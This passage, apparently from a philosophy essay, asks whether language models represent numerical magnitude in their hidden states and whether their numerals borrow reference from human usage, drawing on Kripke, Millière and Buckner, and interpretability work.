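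Theories of selection concern why training produced the late pattern. Hearts evolved because they pump blood, and the thumping noise they make is a by-product. The late pattern could also be a by-product. Each layer adds to the hidden state it receives, so information from early layers can persist even if later layers don't use it. Cacioli quotes Zhu and colleagues' remark that number values in late layers are "simply remembered but not used by the language model". But persistence alone does not explain why the pattern becomes clearer. Later layers may sharpen it for some purpose, or other information that obscured it may fade.

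Both verdicts are as provisional as the contrast between layers. The pushes also don't fully test Williams's first condition. If a model compares two numbers by their distance along the direction, moving both by the same amount should leave its answer unchanged, while moving only one should affect it. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found better evidence that a model uses relations, though not with numbers. They took the change in hidden state that turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" and added it to the state for "China", which led the model to answer "Beijing". The same change worked for many countries but had no effect in 37 percent of cases.

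Mistakes can provide further evidence. On most theories, a representation must be able to be wrong, and Millière and Buckner suggest a way to test whether a wrong representation caused a model's error. Suppose Llama answers that "twenty-eight" is larger than "three dozen". Researchers could check whether the state for "three dozen" lies below the state for "twenty-eight" on the magnitude direction, and whether moving it up to the position for 36 corrects the answer. If both are true, the model probably misrepresented the quantity. If the state was already in the right place, the error arose elsewhere, perhaps in how the model processed the question.

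### Can a model borrow reference from people?

Language models learned their numerals from people who already used them to refer to numbers, which gives the models a possible source of content that infants and animals lack. Saul Kripke argued that a name refers through a chain of uses that leads back to its introduction, so someone who knows almost nothing about a physicist can still refer to him by using his name as others do.

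Millière and Buckner survey several attempts to extend this idea to language models. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model's words can refer if the model counts as part of a linguistic community with the right history. But Kripke required speakers to intend to use a name with the same reference as the people they learned it from, and it is unclear whether models have intentions. Koch replies that a model's design can substitute for this intention, because developers build the model to reproduce patterns of human use. Pepp drops the requirement and holds that mechanical repetition can be enough. Lederman and Mahowald regard models as cultural technologies whose output gets its meaning from the human text it is based on.

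*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that ChatGPT's names are connected to their referents in this way. A bank's message to "Samuel" can refer to a particular customer even if no employee has him in mind, because the bank and its customers share a standing intention about such messages. But ChatGPT learned from a huge amount of text at once, and on this view its training does not link each use of a name to the person the original writer meant.

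This objection is weaker for numerals. Many people are called Samuel, so something has to determine which of them a message refers to. But "47" stands for the same number whoever writes it in decimal notation. Numerals also avoid much of what Lederman and Mahowald call the novel reference problem. A model that invents a name for something seems to need an intention to refer to it. But if a model writes a thirty-digit numeral that nobody has written before, the rules of decimal notation determine which number it stands for. Numerals therefore don't work quite like Kripke's names. Nobody introduced most of them individually, so a model would inherit a practice of using numerals, not a separate chain for each one.

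If models do inherit this practice, a model's "47" refers to a natural number, not to a pure magnitude, much as people who can't tell gold from fool's gold can still refer to gold by relying on others. But this claim is about the words a model produces and does not automatically extend to its hidden states. A photocopy of "47" also refers to forty-seven, although a photocopier has no sense of number. The digit codes might share the numeral's reference, because together they specify which numeral the model should write. The magnitude direction has no counterpart in human-written text, so its content would have to come from how the model uses it.

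Another approach ties meaning to a concept's role in reasoning instead of to a chain of uses. Piantadosi and Hill argue that language models can learn such roles from text, and point out that "justice" is meaningful although it has no clear referent. Number suits this view, since much of what people know about seven is how it relates to other numbers. But in Ned Block's version of the theory, which Millière and Buckner discuss, these roles must connect perception with action. Millière and Buckner also doubt that statistical correlations amount to the right kind of reasoning.

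An infant looking at eight dots knows no numerals, so it can't borrow their reference. If it represents eight, or roughly eight, the content has to come from how its mind responds to collections and uses the result. It might register eight things and still have no way to refer to exactly eight. A language model might refer to eight by borrowing the reference of numerals, even if it can't register eight things.
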